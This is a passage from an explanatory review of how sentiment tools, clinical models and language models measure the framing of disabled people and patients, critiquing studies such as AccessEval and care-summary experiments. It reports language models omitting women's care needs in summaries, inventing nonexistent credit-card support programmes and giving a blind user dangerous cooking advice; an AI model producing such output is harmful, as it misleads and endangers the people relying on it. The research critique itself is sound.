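| sentimentr | 0.71 | 0.37 (0.25–0.63) |
| CoreNLP | 0.09 | 0.04 (0.002–0.55) |

On a typical (median) day, sentimentr rated the notes 71% positive and CoreNLP rated them 9% positive. The tools also mostly ranked patients in different orders, so they differed not only in scale. The three plain word lists correlated fairly well with one another (0.58 to 0.68), but Pattern and sentimentr correlated at 0.33 with each other and at only about 0.09 with CoreNLP. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well several instruments agree, was 0.65 across all six tools, below the 0.7 that researchers often want before they treat instruments as measuring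 one thing.

The five word lists covered only 5.4% to 20.1% of the words in the notes from a typical hospital stay. Many of those words mean something else in a hospital. The Opinion list counts "patient" and "right" as positive, as in "she was very patient with me" and "the right decision". In these notes, "patient" usually means the person in the bed and "right" means the side of the body. Together the two words occurred about 972,000 times, more often than "pain" and "failure" combined. The list also counts "bs" as negative, presumably because angry customers use it, but clinicians use it for breath sounds, bowel sounds or blood sugar.

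The Opinion list scores "support" as positive even in a note describing a patient who needed "ventilatory support" after an arrest. With most of the tools, notes that scored as more positive were associated with slightly more patient-reported pain. Weissman and colleagues wonder whether pain makes staff more sympathetic or sympathetic staff record more pain, but they also suspect a good deal of noise.

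### Why predicting death is not measuring attitude

Despite these errors, four of the six tools gave lower scores on days when patients died, even after Weissman and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, type of unit, other illnesses and severity of organ failure. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means that higher sentiment scores went with lower odds of death.

CoreNLP's odds ratio of 0.04 compares a day of entirely positive notes with a day of entirely negative ones, and such days hardly exist. Half of CoreNLP's daily scores lay between 0.05 and 0.14. The odds of death were about a quarter lower at the top of that range than at the bottom, which is a much smaller but still real association.

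Weissman and colleagues also tested whether sentiment in first-day notes could improve predictions of who would die in hospital. They used the C-statistic, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Adding sentiment left the C-statistic at 0.81 in logistic regression but raised it from 0.95 to 0.97 or 0.98 in random forests, a more flexible method.

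McCoy, Castro and colleagues (2015), in *Sentiment Measured in Hospital Discharge Notes Is Associated with Readmission and Mortality*, had earlier found a clearer link between sentiment and later outcomes. They used Pattern to score positive and negative sentiment separately in the discharge notes of 2,010 psychiatric patients and 15,011 general medical patients in Boston. In both groups, a note one standard deviation more positive than average was associated with a 12% lower risk of readmission at any given time, and among the medical patients, with a 20% lower risk of death as well. Negative sentiment was not significantly associated with either outcome.

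McCoy and colleagues suggest that the tool's scores may partly add up symptoms such as depression, anxiety and pain, and that doctors' attitudes may account for some of the rest. They consider symptoms a less likely explanation for the positive scores. Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues (2018) are less careful in *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality*, where they describe the sentiments in such studies as clinicians' "impressions or attitudes" towards individual patients.

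That last argument seems weak, because positive words can describe good health just as negative ones describe bad health. The most common positive words in the notes Weissman and colleagues studied include "stable", "clear" and "well". A patient who goes home stable, with clear lungs and eating well, is more likely to be alive a year later, regardless of the doctor's attitude toward him.

A patient's condition affects both the words in the note and what happens to the patient afterwards. Suppose a kind doctor and a contemptuous one each describe the same man with heart failure. Both have to write "heart failure", and the word "failure" lowers both scores, so both scores predict that he is at risk. The tool would predict deaths even if the doctors had no feelings about their patients. A researcher studying framing would need to know how the two notes differ, which an association between scores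 and death doesn't show. Weissman and colleagues similarly distinguish an objective term such as "cardiac arrest", which sounds negative, from a sentence calling a patient "unpleasant and uncooperative", which also expresses an attitude towards the patient.

McCoy and colleagues adjusted for the Charlson index, which summarises a patient's other illnesses. But two people with the same illnesses can leave hospital in very different states, and their notes would reflect that.

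Some of McCoy and colleagues' other results fit better with the idea that the scores reflect clinicians' attitudes. Psychiatric patients with public insurance got less positive notes, but medical patients with public insurance didn't. McCoy and colleagues point out that psychiatric staff at this hospital have to think about insurance every day, while medical staff rarely do. The difference could reflect prejudice, or psychiatrists may write more about poverty and the difficulty of finding further care. The researchers didn't know which doctor wrote which note, so they couldn't check whether some doctors wrote more harshly than others about similar patients.

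In their review *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) see little value in sentiment analysis even for prediction. They cite a study of 27,477 intensive care patients in which adding the sentiment of nursing notes to a standard severity score raised the C-statistic from 0.809 to 0.819, and conclude that sentiment is almost entirely redundant with the severity score. If so, the tools are mostly an indirect measure of how ill people are.

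They also warn that notes written near the end of life can make a tool seem better than it is. Once a family and a medical team have agreed to stop treatment, the notes will mention comfort care and bereavement support, so a model that detects those words is only detecting the decision. General sentiment tools can also give misleading scores, because "patient comfortable" may describe someone who is dying. *Relationship between the sentiment of nursing notes and one-year mortality* (2025), which used TextBlob to score notes about older people with sepsis, left out notes from the last 12 hours before death. Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend also checking the results with notes from the last 24 and 48 hours left out.

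### Clinical sentiment is a different question from framing

Some researchers now measure clinical sentiment instead of feelings. Clinical sentiment is whether a medical note suggests that the patient is improving or deteriorating. This is a sensible thing to measure in intensive care notes, though even experts find it hard to judge.

Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, asked two consultants and three registrars to read 300 notes from the Boston hospital that Weissman and colleagues studied. For each note, they judged whether the writer believed the patient was improving or going to improve, was deteriorating, or was doing neither, or whether the writer gave no indication. The work took 15 months, and ten other clinicians dropped out.

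The five showed slight agreement, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.19 (Fleiss kappa is the version of kappa for more than two raters). They agreed most on notes from the last day before a death. All five chose the same answer for only 32 notes, 17 by physicians and 15 by nurses.

Nagoor and colleagues then trained three clinical language models for the task and compared them with a lexicon built for intensive care. The table shows how often each matched the clinicians.

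| Notes | Number | Trained clinical models | Intensive care lexicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' notes, all five agreed | 17 | 82% | 35% |
| Physicians' notes, at least four agreed | 46 | 76% | 28% |
| Nurses' notes, all five agreed | 15 | 71% | 40% |
| Nurses' notes, at least four agreed | 64 | 68% | 25% |

If all 17 physicians' notes went into the test, 82% means 14 correct and 35% means 6, so each note changes the score by about six percentage points. This makes the exact figures uncertain, but the models were well ahead in every row. The notes are also the easy ones, because accuracy can't be measured on a note when the experts disagree about the answer.

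The lexicon's poor result is surprising because clinicians had reviewed its 103 negative and 72 positive words and phrases. Martin-Loeches and Cai report that in the developers' own study, the lexicon and a companion model matched clinicians' labels much better than general sentiment tools did. Nagoor and colleagues note that the developers worked with fragments of notes. Whole notes may be harder for a lexicon because they mention old problems alongside new ones.

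The lexicon was particularly bad at recognising patients who were improving. Nagoor and colleagues observe that clinicians keep recording a problem until the patient gets significantly better. For a disabled patient, they never stop recording some problems. If a man with a spinal injury recovers from pneumonia, the note on the day he goes home will still mention paralysis, a catheter and a risk of pressure sores.

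Nagoor and colleagues trained their models on notes labelled by timing. They labelled notes from just after admission or just before death as negative, and notes from just before a patient went home as positive. This let them use more than 21,000 training notes without asking clinicians to read them. The method worked well except for patients who stayed six days or less. The models' accuracy for these patients fell to 46%, probably because many of them were already recovering quickly when the notes labelled negative were written.

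None of this has much to do with how a writer presents a disabled person. Three invented notes show the difference.

| Note | Clinical sentiment | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| "This delightful man is fading, and his wife is with him." | Deteriorating | Respectful |
| "Walking again. Still milks his disability for attention." | Improving | Demeaning |
| "Paraplegic since 1998, runs his own business." | Neither | Respectful |

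A perfect tool for clinical sentiment would label the first note negative and the second positive, so an auditor who used it to look for prejudice would investigate the wrong doctor. Higher accuracy on Nagoor and colleagues' test wouldn't prevent this, because the five clinicians never judged whether a note was respectful.

Morsy, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes*, take the sentiment of a medical note to mean how a patient would feel on reading it. This third meaning is closer to what a disabled person might care about, though a tactful letter about a bad test result can still upset someone.

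Researchers used several sentiment tools on 16,447 hospital notes about people with mental health diagnoses. VADER labelled 45% of the notes negative and less than 1% neutral, while TextBlob labelled 1% negative and 60% neutral. An estimate of how negatively the hospital writes about psychiatric patients would therefore depend heavily on the choice of tool.

Changing the question had a similar effect. When Morsy and colleagues asked DeepSeek-7B, a small language model, for the general sentiment of the notes, it labelled 99% of them neutral. When they asked how the patient would feel, it labelled only 46% of the same notes neutral and 43% positive.

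Two people also judged a sample of notes from the patient's point of view. On the 144 notes where they agreed, VADER and TextBlob both had an F1 score of 0.23, averaged over the three labels, and the best language model scored only 0.37. No patients took part, so the human labels are guesses about how a patient would react.

### Care summaries with better scores and less detail

Rickman's study of care records in London is the clearest case of a worse description receiving a higher sentiment score. Gender differences in summaries matter because councils have started using language models to summarize case notes, and a manager who has never met someone may rely on the summary to decide how soon to send help.

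The 617 records date from 2010 to 2020. The people in them were 82.5 years old on average, and 361 of the records were originally about women. Rickman used Llama 3 to correct spelling and punctuation, then had it rewrite each record with the gender changed. For example, "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", while details such as dementia and the flat stayed the same. Rickman removed records that would make no sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length.

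Llama 3, Gemma, T5 and BART then summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, which may have given it some advantage.

When Rickman checked the classifiers on the original pairs, the effect size for gender was between 0.33 and 0.39 for DistilBERT, which Rickman dropped, and below 0.02 for SiEBERT and the regard classifier. According to the appendix of Rickman's working paper, the DistilBERT model was a multilingual version, so the result doesn't show that the film-review version has the same fault.

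The two remaining classifiers' scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09, and moved in opposite directions as summaries got longer. Longer summaries can include more diagnoses, which could explain why SiEBERT's scores fell, but Rickman didn't test this.

SiEBERT and regard both gave Gemma's summaries of women higher scores than its summaries of the same records rewritten about men, by 0.042 and 0.007 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. The SiEBERT gap amounts to roughly four more positive sentences in every hundred. Someone who equates a low score with bias would conclude that Gemma was slightly biased against men.

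Rickman's word counts lead to a different conclusion.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma described men's needs more directly. Its summaries for men also used about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health. Its summaries for women more often began by describing the document ("The text describes...") and then included less about the person. Rickman didn't measure how much each word changed the sentiment scores, but more frequent use of "unable" and of words for illness is the kind of difference that would lower the men's scores. "Happy" and "able" were also more common for men, which would tend to raise them.

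In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which became "subsequent health complications" in the woman's version. In another pair, the man is 84 and lives alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. The woman's summary reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." This wording is more positive, but it could lead to her getting fewer care visits.

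Single pairs like these could be chance, because the models produce slightly different text each time. The counts are much stronger evidence, and Rickman found a similar pattern with Gemma in about 400 artificial case notes. Gemma left things out of the women's summaries rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman checked the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 terms that appeared in a summary but not in the original record.

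Councils allocate care according to need, so the vaguer descriptions of women's needs may harm them even though their summaries score better on sentiment. Rickman didn't follow any decisions about care, and a social worker who visits would presumably notice much of what the summary omitted, but the summary might affect how soon anyone visits. Trying to close the sentiment gap could make matters worse, because the easiest way to raise the men's scores would be to describe their needs just as vaguely, which could hide conditions such as delirium in both groups.

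The other models' results show why average scores aren't enough, even when gaps are small. BART added a sentence to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the man's. This is much closer to what a researcher studying negative framing is looking for. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. These counts are too small for a significant result, but one such sentence could change how a care worker treats someone.

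A classifier trained on care records might make fewer mistakes. Rickman knew of none, and points out that the developers of one would have to decide how negative conditions and care needs are relative to one another. They would have to decide, for example, whether dementia is worse than blindness. Disabled people and clinicians might give very different answers, so the training labels would build one side's view into the classifier.

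Rickman's study concerns gender among older people who use care services. It doesn't compare disabled people with non-disabled people, and in LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* Rickman stresses that the research found problems with one model. Llama 3, which also dates from 2024, showed no significant gender differences even in single words. The method is also harder to apply to disability, because changing "Mrs" to "Mr" doesn't alter a person's needs, but deleting mentions of her dementia changes what a good summary should contain.

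## What a sentiment gap between two groups of texts can consist of

A sentiment gap between texts about disabled people and texts about other people can have several causes, partly because writing about a disabled person often requires mentioning things that other texts don't. Suppose a researcher scores 500 newspaper stories about deaf people and 500 about hearing people, and the stories about deaf people average 0.25 lower. Some of that difference might come from the phrase "hearing loss", and some from the stories' topics, length and authors. Some may also come from journalists presenting deaf people less favourably, which is what the researcher wanted to detect.

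### Separating the parts

With a plain word list such as AFINN, a researcher can calculate exactly how much each word contributes to a gap. The contribution is the word's valence multiplied by the difference in its average count per text between the two groups. Suppose the average story about deaf people contains 0.6 more uses of "loss" than the average comparison story, 0.2 more of "excluded" and 0.5 more of "support". The gap is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = −1.2. Without "loss" it would be +0.6, and the stories about deaf people would have the higher average score.

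This shows which words produce a gap but not why writers used them. It also doesn't work for trained classifiers or for VADER's compound score, which isn't a simple sum. For those, researchers have to change the texts or choose different ones, then score again.

To measure the effect of the disability term, researchers can replace it with the same neutral word in both groups, although longer texts will still contain related words. They can also insert "who has hearing loss" into the stories about hearing people. If that lowers those stories' average score by 0.15, the phrase alone could explain about 0.15 of the 0.25 gap.

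Topic is harder to remove. *Topic Bias in Emotion Classification* (2023) reports that in one collection of texts labelled for emotion, texts about dogs tended to be labelled with disgust and texts about driving with fear. A classifier trained on that collection may learn to predict disgust whenever a dog appears, including in stories about guide dogs.

Researchers can control for topic by matching each text with one that is as similar as possible in everything except disability. Field, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, did this for race and gender by pairing biographies that shared Wikipedia categories, giving more weight to rare categories than to common ones such as "Living people". They studied article length, not sentiment, but topic differences can distort either comparison. Before matching, articles about Asian Americans were longer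 than the comparison articles (738 words against 711), but after matching they were shorter (792 against 854). Articles about African Americans were much longer than the comparison articles before matching and about the same length after.

Matching works only where a counterpart exists. A story about a six-month wait for a hearing aid may not have an obvious counterpart, as a story about a deaf teacher's new job does. Field and colleagues discarded articles without a good match, so their conclusions apply only to the people they could match.

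It may also be wrong to remove the effect of topic, because framing includes what a writer chooses to cover. A newspaper that mentions disabled people only in stories about benefit fraud frames them negatively even if each story is fair. Matching those stories with other fraud stories would make the sentiment gap disappear.

*Matching with Text Data* (2018) deals with this by measuring the gap before and after matching articles by story. Human readers judged how favourable articles from 13 online news outlets were to the Democratic and Republican parties in the United States. The gap that remains after matching reflects how outlets cover the news, and the change in the gap reflects which stories they choose. Story choice mattered mainly for the more partisan outlets, such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and even there its effect tended to be small.

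The matching used only nouns and verbs, because matching on loaded adjectives could have removed the slant it was meant to reveal. For disability, matching on nouns may also remove slant, since "burden" and "sufferer" are loaded nouns.

Genre and speaker can contribute to a sentiment gap because people write differently in a complaint, a eulogy and a job application, and a disabled person writes about disability differently from a proud parent. The simplest remedy is to compare texts of the same kind by similar authors. Bombieri and colleagues could do this with model-written posts because they gave the models nearly the same instructions for "a person" as for a disabled person. But the posts still differed in length, averaging 238 tokens for disabled characters and 178 for "a person". Most posts were positive, so the extra length probably raised the disabled characters' VADER scores and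 could have hidden part of a gap. Scoring each sentence separately, or comparing only posts of similar length, would show how much length affected the gap.

Bombieri and colleagues also counted words with EmoLex, a list that links words to emotions. All three models used more words for sadness and fewer for joy when writing as a disabled person, a difference that VADER's positive and negative labels did not show. Among the words most typical of the disabled characters' posts, 39% of the emotional associations were negative, compared with 21% for "a person". But those words include disability terms from the prompts, such as "disability", "palsy" and "blindness", which probably account for some of this gap too.

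### AccessEval

AccessEval, a test of 21 language models by Panda and colleagues, has most of these problems. It won a Social Impact Award at the language technology conference EMNLP in November 2025.

GPT-4o wrote questions in six areas of life, which were then checked by hand. Each of the 234 neutral questions is paired with nine versions, one for each type of disability, which makes 2,106 pairs. For example, "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" becomes "How do I plan for an emergency fund as a person with Speech Impairments?" Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

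Panda and colleagues scored the answers with VADER and the regard classifier, and had another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rate their quality out of ten. For each measure, they report the share of pairs in which the answer about disability scored at least 5% worse than the neutral answer. The VADER share ranged from 50% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 62% for Llama 3.2 3B. They conclude that the models have a systematic bias.

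### What the share would be by chance

If the two answers in each pair were interchangeable, the one about disability would still score lower about half the time. Pairs within 5% of each other don't count, so the expected share is

(100% − share of pairs within 5%) / 2

If a tenth of the pairs are that close, the share expected by chance is 45%. The reported results of 50% to 62% would then be 5 to 17 percentage points above chance.

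The margin of error is also wider than it would be for 2,106 independent pairs, because Panda and colleagues compare each neutral answer with nine others. One unusually cheerful answer about cruises can make nine answers about disability look worse. If all ten answers were interchangeable, a model's share could easily fall about four points above or below chance. Llama 3.2 3B's 62% is well outside that range, but Phi-4's 50% might not be.

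The share is at least 50% for all 21 models, so VADER scores probably tend to fall when a question mentions a disability. Panda and colleagues also report significance tests, but the p-values for Llama 3.1 8B don't match their t-statistics, so the shares are safer evidence.

The simplest way to settle this would be to publish the share of pairs in which the *neutral* answer scored at least 5% worse. A share of 35%, against 55% for disability, would show a clear fall in sentiment, while 48% against 50% would show almost no difference.

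### The 5% line on a long answer

The chance level depends on how many pairs have similar scores, which depends on which of VADER's scores Panda and colleagues used. On the compound score, long answers cluster near 1. An answer whose valences sum to *S* = 20 scores 0.982. A score 5% lower is 0.933, which corresponds to an *S* of about 10, so the answer about disability would have to lose about half of its net positive valence to count as worse.

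If the answers were that long and positive, most pairs would probably score within 5% of each other. If 70% of pairs were that close, chance alone would produce a share of only 15%, and a result of 50% to 62% would be far above it. Such a result would also be rather hard to believe, because half the advice given to disabled people would have to be much gloomier.

Panda and colleagues say that VADER gives polarity scores and that a "higher positive score" means a more favourable answer. They may therefore have used VADER's other output, the share of a text that is positive. On that measure, a fall from 0.20 to 0.19 is enough to reach the 5% threshold, so few pairs would be within 5% and the chance level would be close to half. This would fit the results better, but more practical detail could then make an answer count as worse. An answer that lists screen readers, Braille displays and magnification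 software contains many words with no valence, which lower the share of positive ones.

The choice of a 5% threshold also affects the result. When Panda and colleagues tried different thresholds on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of worse answers was 85% at a threshold of 1%, 58% at 5%, 30% at 10% and 12% at 20%. They say these figures come from the judge's scores, but in their main results they report 45% for the judge and 59% for VADER on this model, so it isn't clear which measure they tested. If 85% is right for either measure, it is good evidence of a real fall because it is far above half.

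### Comparing with a harmless change

Even a fall well above chance may have little to do with disability, because language models react to many changes in a question. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias.

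They recommend comparing every such test with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of the text, since bigger edits change more answers. When they applied this standard to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did, and none of the five concerned gender. Running the same prompt several times to measure random variation wasn't an adequate substitute, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded the random variation were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

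The method can still detect bias. Yang and colleagues used it to show that Qwen3-32B was slightly less likely to identify someone as a professor rather than a nurse when the biography was about a woman. But the test is strict, and a real effect can fail it because a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning.

For AccessEval, a paraphrase of the neutral question would be too weak a control, because "with vision impairments" adds a requirement to the question. A better control might add a different requirement, as in "How can parents support children with younger siblings in their education at home?" If 54% of the answers to such questions also scored at least 5% lower than the neutral ones, a figure of 55% for disability would be very weak evidence of an effect specific to disability.

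### Topic and terms in the AccessEval results

The results for different areas of life suggest that topic affects the scores. The table shows the share of answers about disability that scored at least 5% worse, averaged over the models.

| Area | VADER | Regard | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality | 65.6% | 49.6% | 35.4% |
| Education | 58.8% | 50.8% | 34.2% |
| Healthcare | 56.2% | 51.3% | 43.3% |
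| Media | 52.2% | 59.6% | 41.2% |
| Technology | 50.5% | 62.2% | 47.7% |
| Finance | 47.4% | 62.8% | 40.1% |

Panda and colleagues think that the VADER result for hospitality reflects overly negative or emotional language about accessible travel, but it may mostly reflect how positive answers about travel are when disability isn't mentioned. An ordinary answer about going on a cruise is full of pleasant words about food, beaches and relaxing, while an answer for a traveller with a mobility impairment has to use some of its words on ramps, cabin doors and medical equipment. An ordinary answer about emergency funds already mentions debt and job loss, so adding a paragraph about available support might even raise the score. A researcher could check this explanation with travel questions that add a different practical constraint, such as a tight budget or a large dog.

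Some of the paired questions also ask for quite different things. "How can AI improve diagnostics?" invites a hopeful overview, but the matching question is about diagnosing patients with "Mental Health and Behavioral Disorders".

The results vary just as much by disability type. The VADER share is 67% for hearing impairments but 44% for mental health and behavioural disorders. Panda and colleagues suggest that models are more careful about mental health and make fewer mistakes there. That may be right, but the phrase "hearing loss" probably also accounts for part of the difference.

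### Three measures that disagree

Panda and colleagues report that their three measures don't correlate and conclude that bias takes several distinct forms. Alternatively, at least one of the measures may not detect bias.

The explanation makes sense for the judge, because an answer's accuracy need not match its tone. When asked about credit cards for people with mental health disorders, Llama 3.1 8B listed six cards and claimed that each "offers a mental health program that provides access to resources and support". According to the judge, no such programmes exist, and it gave the answer 5 out of 10, compared with 8 for the answer to the neutral question. The answer could have badly misled a disabled user, but a lexicon tool would probably have scored its promises of support as positive.

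The judge's shares may also be stronger evidence than they appear. They range from 23% to 57%, mostly below VADER's, but the judge's scores out of ten often tie, so the chance level should be well below half. Panda and colleagues had three people rate 1,200 answers, and the judge's scores agreed closely with theirs (a rank correlation of 0.84). They did not compare VADER or regard scores with human ratings.

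But the judge used different standards for the two kinds of answer. It was told to look for disability-specific accommodations and accessibility standards in answers about disability, and for general usability in neutral answers. The example review in the disability instructions had a score of 7 out of 10, compared with 8 in the neutral instructions. The human raters followed the judge's instructions, so their agreement with it doesn't rule out harsher marking of the disability answers.

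Some of the lower quality may come from ignorance. Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 models general questions about accessibility and found that the answers seldom covered speech impairments, the category in which AccessEval's judge marked down the most answers. They also cite Jha and colleagues (2024), who reduced stereotyped answers by training models to follow instructions better. An answer that comes from ignorance may harm a disabled user as much as one that comes from prejudice, but the remedy is different.

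VADER and regard are harder to reconcile. Both are supposed to show whether an answer is favourable, yet they rank the six areas of life in exactly opposite order. Across the nine disability types, however, the published figures give a positive rank correlation of about 0.58, and across the 21 models they give a weak negative one of about −0.26. It seems more likely that at least one of the tools is responding mainly to topic than that they are detecting two distinct forms of bias. One reason is that Sheng and colleagues trained the regard classifier on single sentences about people, not on pages of advice about podcasts and emergency funds.

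Panda and colleagues could test their explanation by asking disabled readers to rate the tone and respectfulness of the answers separately. If VADER scores matched the tone ratings and regard scores matched the respectfulness ratings, the two tools would be measuring different qualities that both matter.

The study found that larger models gave more accurate answers but didn't improve on VADER or regard, and Panda and colleagues infer that scale doesn't fix biased tone. But if those scores mostly reflect topics and disability terms, we wouldn't expect them to improve with scale, because larger models get the same questions.

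### A gap with no difference behind it

A classifier can produce a sentiment gap between two groups of texts just by making mistakes at different rates in each, even if writers demean people equally often in both. This is called differential error.

Suppose 10% of the texts about disabled people and 10% of the comparison texts are demeaning, and a researcher counts every text with a negative score as demeaning. The classifier gives a negative score to 60% of the demeaning texts in both groups. Among the texts that aren't demeaning, it gives a negative score to 30% of those about disabled people, because they mention pain, diagnoses and broken lifts, but to only 10% of the comparison texts. The researcher would therefore count 33 of every 100 texts about disabled people as demeaning, and 15 of every 100 comparison texts, although the true number is 10 in each group.

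| | Disability texts | Comparison texts |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning, scored negative | 6 | 6 |
| Demeaning, missed | 4 | 4 |
| Not demeaning, scored negative | 27 | 9 |
| Not demeaning, not scored negative | 63 | 81 |
| **Total scored negative** | **33** | **15** |

The researcher finds negative scores for 33% of the disability texts and 15% of the comparison texts, and reports that writers demean disabled people more than twice as often, although the true difference in how often they demean people is zero.

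In general, if *p* is the share of texts that are demeaning, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, then

share scored negative = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

When *p* and *s* are the same in both groups, the whole gap comes from the difference in *f*. Here the gap is 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 18 percentage points.

Collecting more texts doesn't help, because it would only measure the same 33% and 15% more precisely. A respectable overall accuracy can also hide the problem. This classifier labels 78% of all the texts correctly, but 87% of the comparison texts and only 69% of the disability texts. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) warns that even very accurate classifiers can distort later comparisons in this way, and its review found that communication researchers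 largely ignore the problem. Researchers can correct for it if they have people label a sample of the texts.

### A real difference with no gap

Classifier errors can also hide a difference between the groups. Suppose writers demean disabled people in 20 of 100 texts and other people in 5 of 100. Five of the 20 texts demeaning disabled people are openly hostile, and 15 are condescending, like the remark about the woman who filled in a form by herself. All 5 demeaning comparison texts are hostile. The classifier gives every hostile text a negative score and every condescending text a positive one, and it wrongly gives a negative score to 10% of the harmless texts in both groups. It therefore scores 13% of the texts about disabled people as negative, compared with 14.5% of the comparison texts.

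The classifier scores 13% of the disability texts as negative, 5% because they are hostile and 8% by mistake. It scores 14.5% of the comparison texts as negative, 5% because they are hostile and 9.5% by mistake. The researcher concludes from these similar rates that writers treat the two groups about equally, although they demean disabled people four times as often as the comparison group. If the researcher compared average scores instead, the 15 condescending texts would raise the disability group's average, which could easily end up above the comparison group's.

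## Language models and ableism detectors as replacements

An alternative to scoring sentiment is to try to detect ableism directly. Researchers have tried toxicity classifiers, general-purpose language models asked directly about ableism, and classifiers trained on labelled examples. Most have judged these tools by how closely their results match the opinions of disabled people or of annotators trained to recognise ableism. The results depend a good deal on who the raters were and what the researchers asked them to do.

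### Ratings of 200 social media comments

*Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024) compared three toxicity classifiers and four language models with disabled people. The figures here come from the 2025 conference version, not the earlier preprint.

The researchers searched Twitter and Reddit for posts from 2019 to 2024 in which disabled people called out remarks as "ableist" or "offensive", and added remarks that disabled people had reported in earlier studies. Of the resulting 175 ableist comments, they classed 113 as implicit, such as patronising remarks and intrusive questions, and 62 as explicit, such as slurs and threats. They also collected 25 comments that weren't ableist.

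In the United States, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people rated comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. The language models rated both on the same scale, and the toxicity classifiers scored only toxicity. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 3.34 | – | – |
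| Azure AI Content Safety | 3.39 | – | – |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 4.03 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |

The classifiers' toxicity scores are roughly half those of disabled people, but this comparison is a little unfair. Survey participants and the language models were told that a disabled person was reading the comment, while the classifiers received only the comment. "Does your reproductive system work properly?" sounds much worse if you know that a stranger is asking a wheelchair user. Perspective's score also estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, not how toxic they find it.

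A fairer comparison is how far each instrument separates the ableist comments from the others. Disabled people rated the ableist comments 4.5 points more toxic on average. The difference was 3.3 to 4.0 points for the language models and 1.4 to 2.1 for the classifiers, so the language models still perform much better.

The language models did less well at ranking individual comments. Their toxicity ratings of the ableist comments had only moderate rank correlations with disabled people's ratings, between 0.36 and 0.51, while Azure's and OpenAI's classifiers both reached about 0.57. The classifiers' figures may include the 25 harmless comments, which would inflate them. Llama's average toxicity rating was almost the same as disabled people's, but its correlation was 0.48, so it must have rated many comments too high and many others too low.

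Compliments caused some of the largest errors. Disabled people gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" a toxicity rating of 8.4, and Gemini gave it 2.6.

Asking about ableism instead of toxicity changed the language models' answers. Claude's average rating for the ableist comments rose from 6.50 to 8.23, whereas disabled people's average barely changed, presumably because they consider ableism toxic. Gemini's ableism ratings were closer to those of non-disabled people. An auditor who uses a language model therefore has to ask about what they want to measure. The language-model judge in AccessEval, for example, rated the quality of answers and not their framing.

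The language models also raised false alarms. One comment pointed out that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and harms them. Disabled people rated the comment 1.3 for ableism, while Llama rated it 6.0 and Claude rated it 6.6.

We can't estimate from this study how often this would happen in ordinary writing. The researchers found the ableist comments by looking for complaints, and some of the 25 others had nothing to do with disability ("Reddit is so toxic sometimes!"). An auditor with thousands of mostly harmless texts needs to know the false alarm rate on harmless texts *about disability*, and 25 comments are far too few to estimate it.

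### Polite answers that do harm

Toxicity classifiers do even worse on text written by language models, which is seldom rude. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) gave 175 prompts to each of Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two annotators from a group of four with experience of disability labelled each of the 525 answers as harmful or safe, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Together they judged 124 answers harmful.

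OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of the harmful answers (about one answer), and a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier flagged 2% (about two). Neither flagged any harmful answer outside the stereotyping category.

Some of these harms have little to do with tone. One prompt asks how a blind person can cook an egg. Telling that person to touch the hot pan is dangerous however kind the wording, and neither a sentiment score nor a toxicity score measures that danger. Kim and colleagues chose not to release an automated judge because they think people with relevant experience have to judge the responses.

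### Different standards in India and the United States

Disabled people's ratings also depend on which disabled people are asked. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) had 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rate 100 of the 200 comments from 0 to 10. They also tested four American language models and four Indian ones.

Indian raters gave the 85 ableist comments in English an average ableism rating of 6.97, and American raters gave them 6.47. The American models' averages ranged from 7.61 to 9.32 and the Indian models' from 4.01 to 7.04. Phutane and Vashistha conclude that American models overrate ableist harm and Indian models mostly underrate it.

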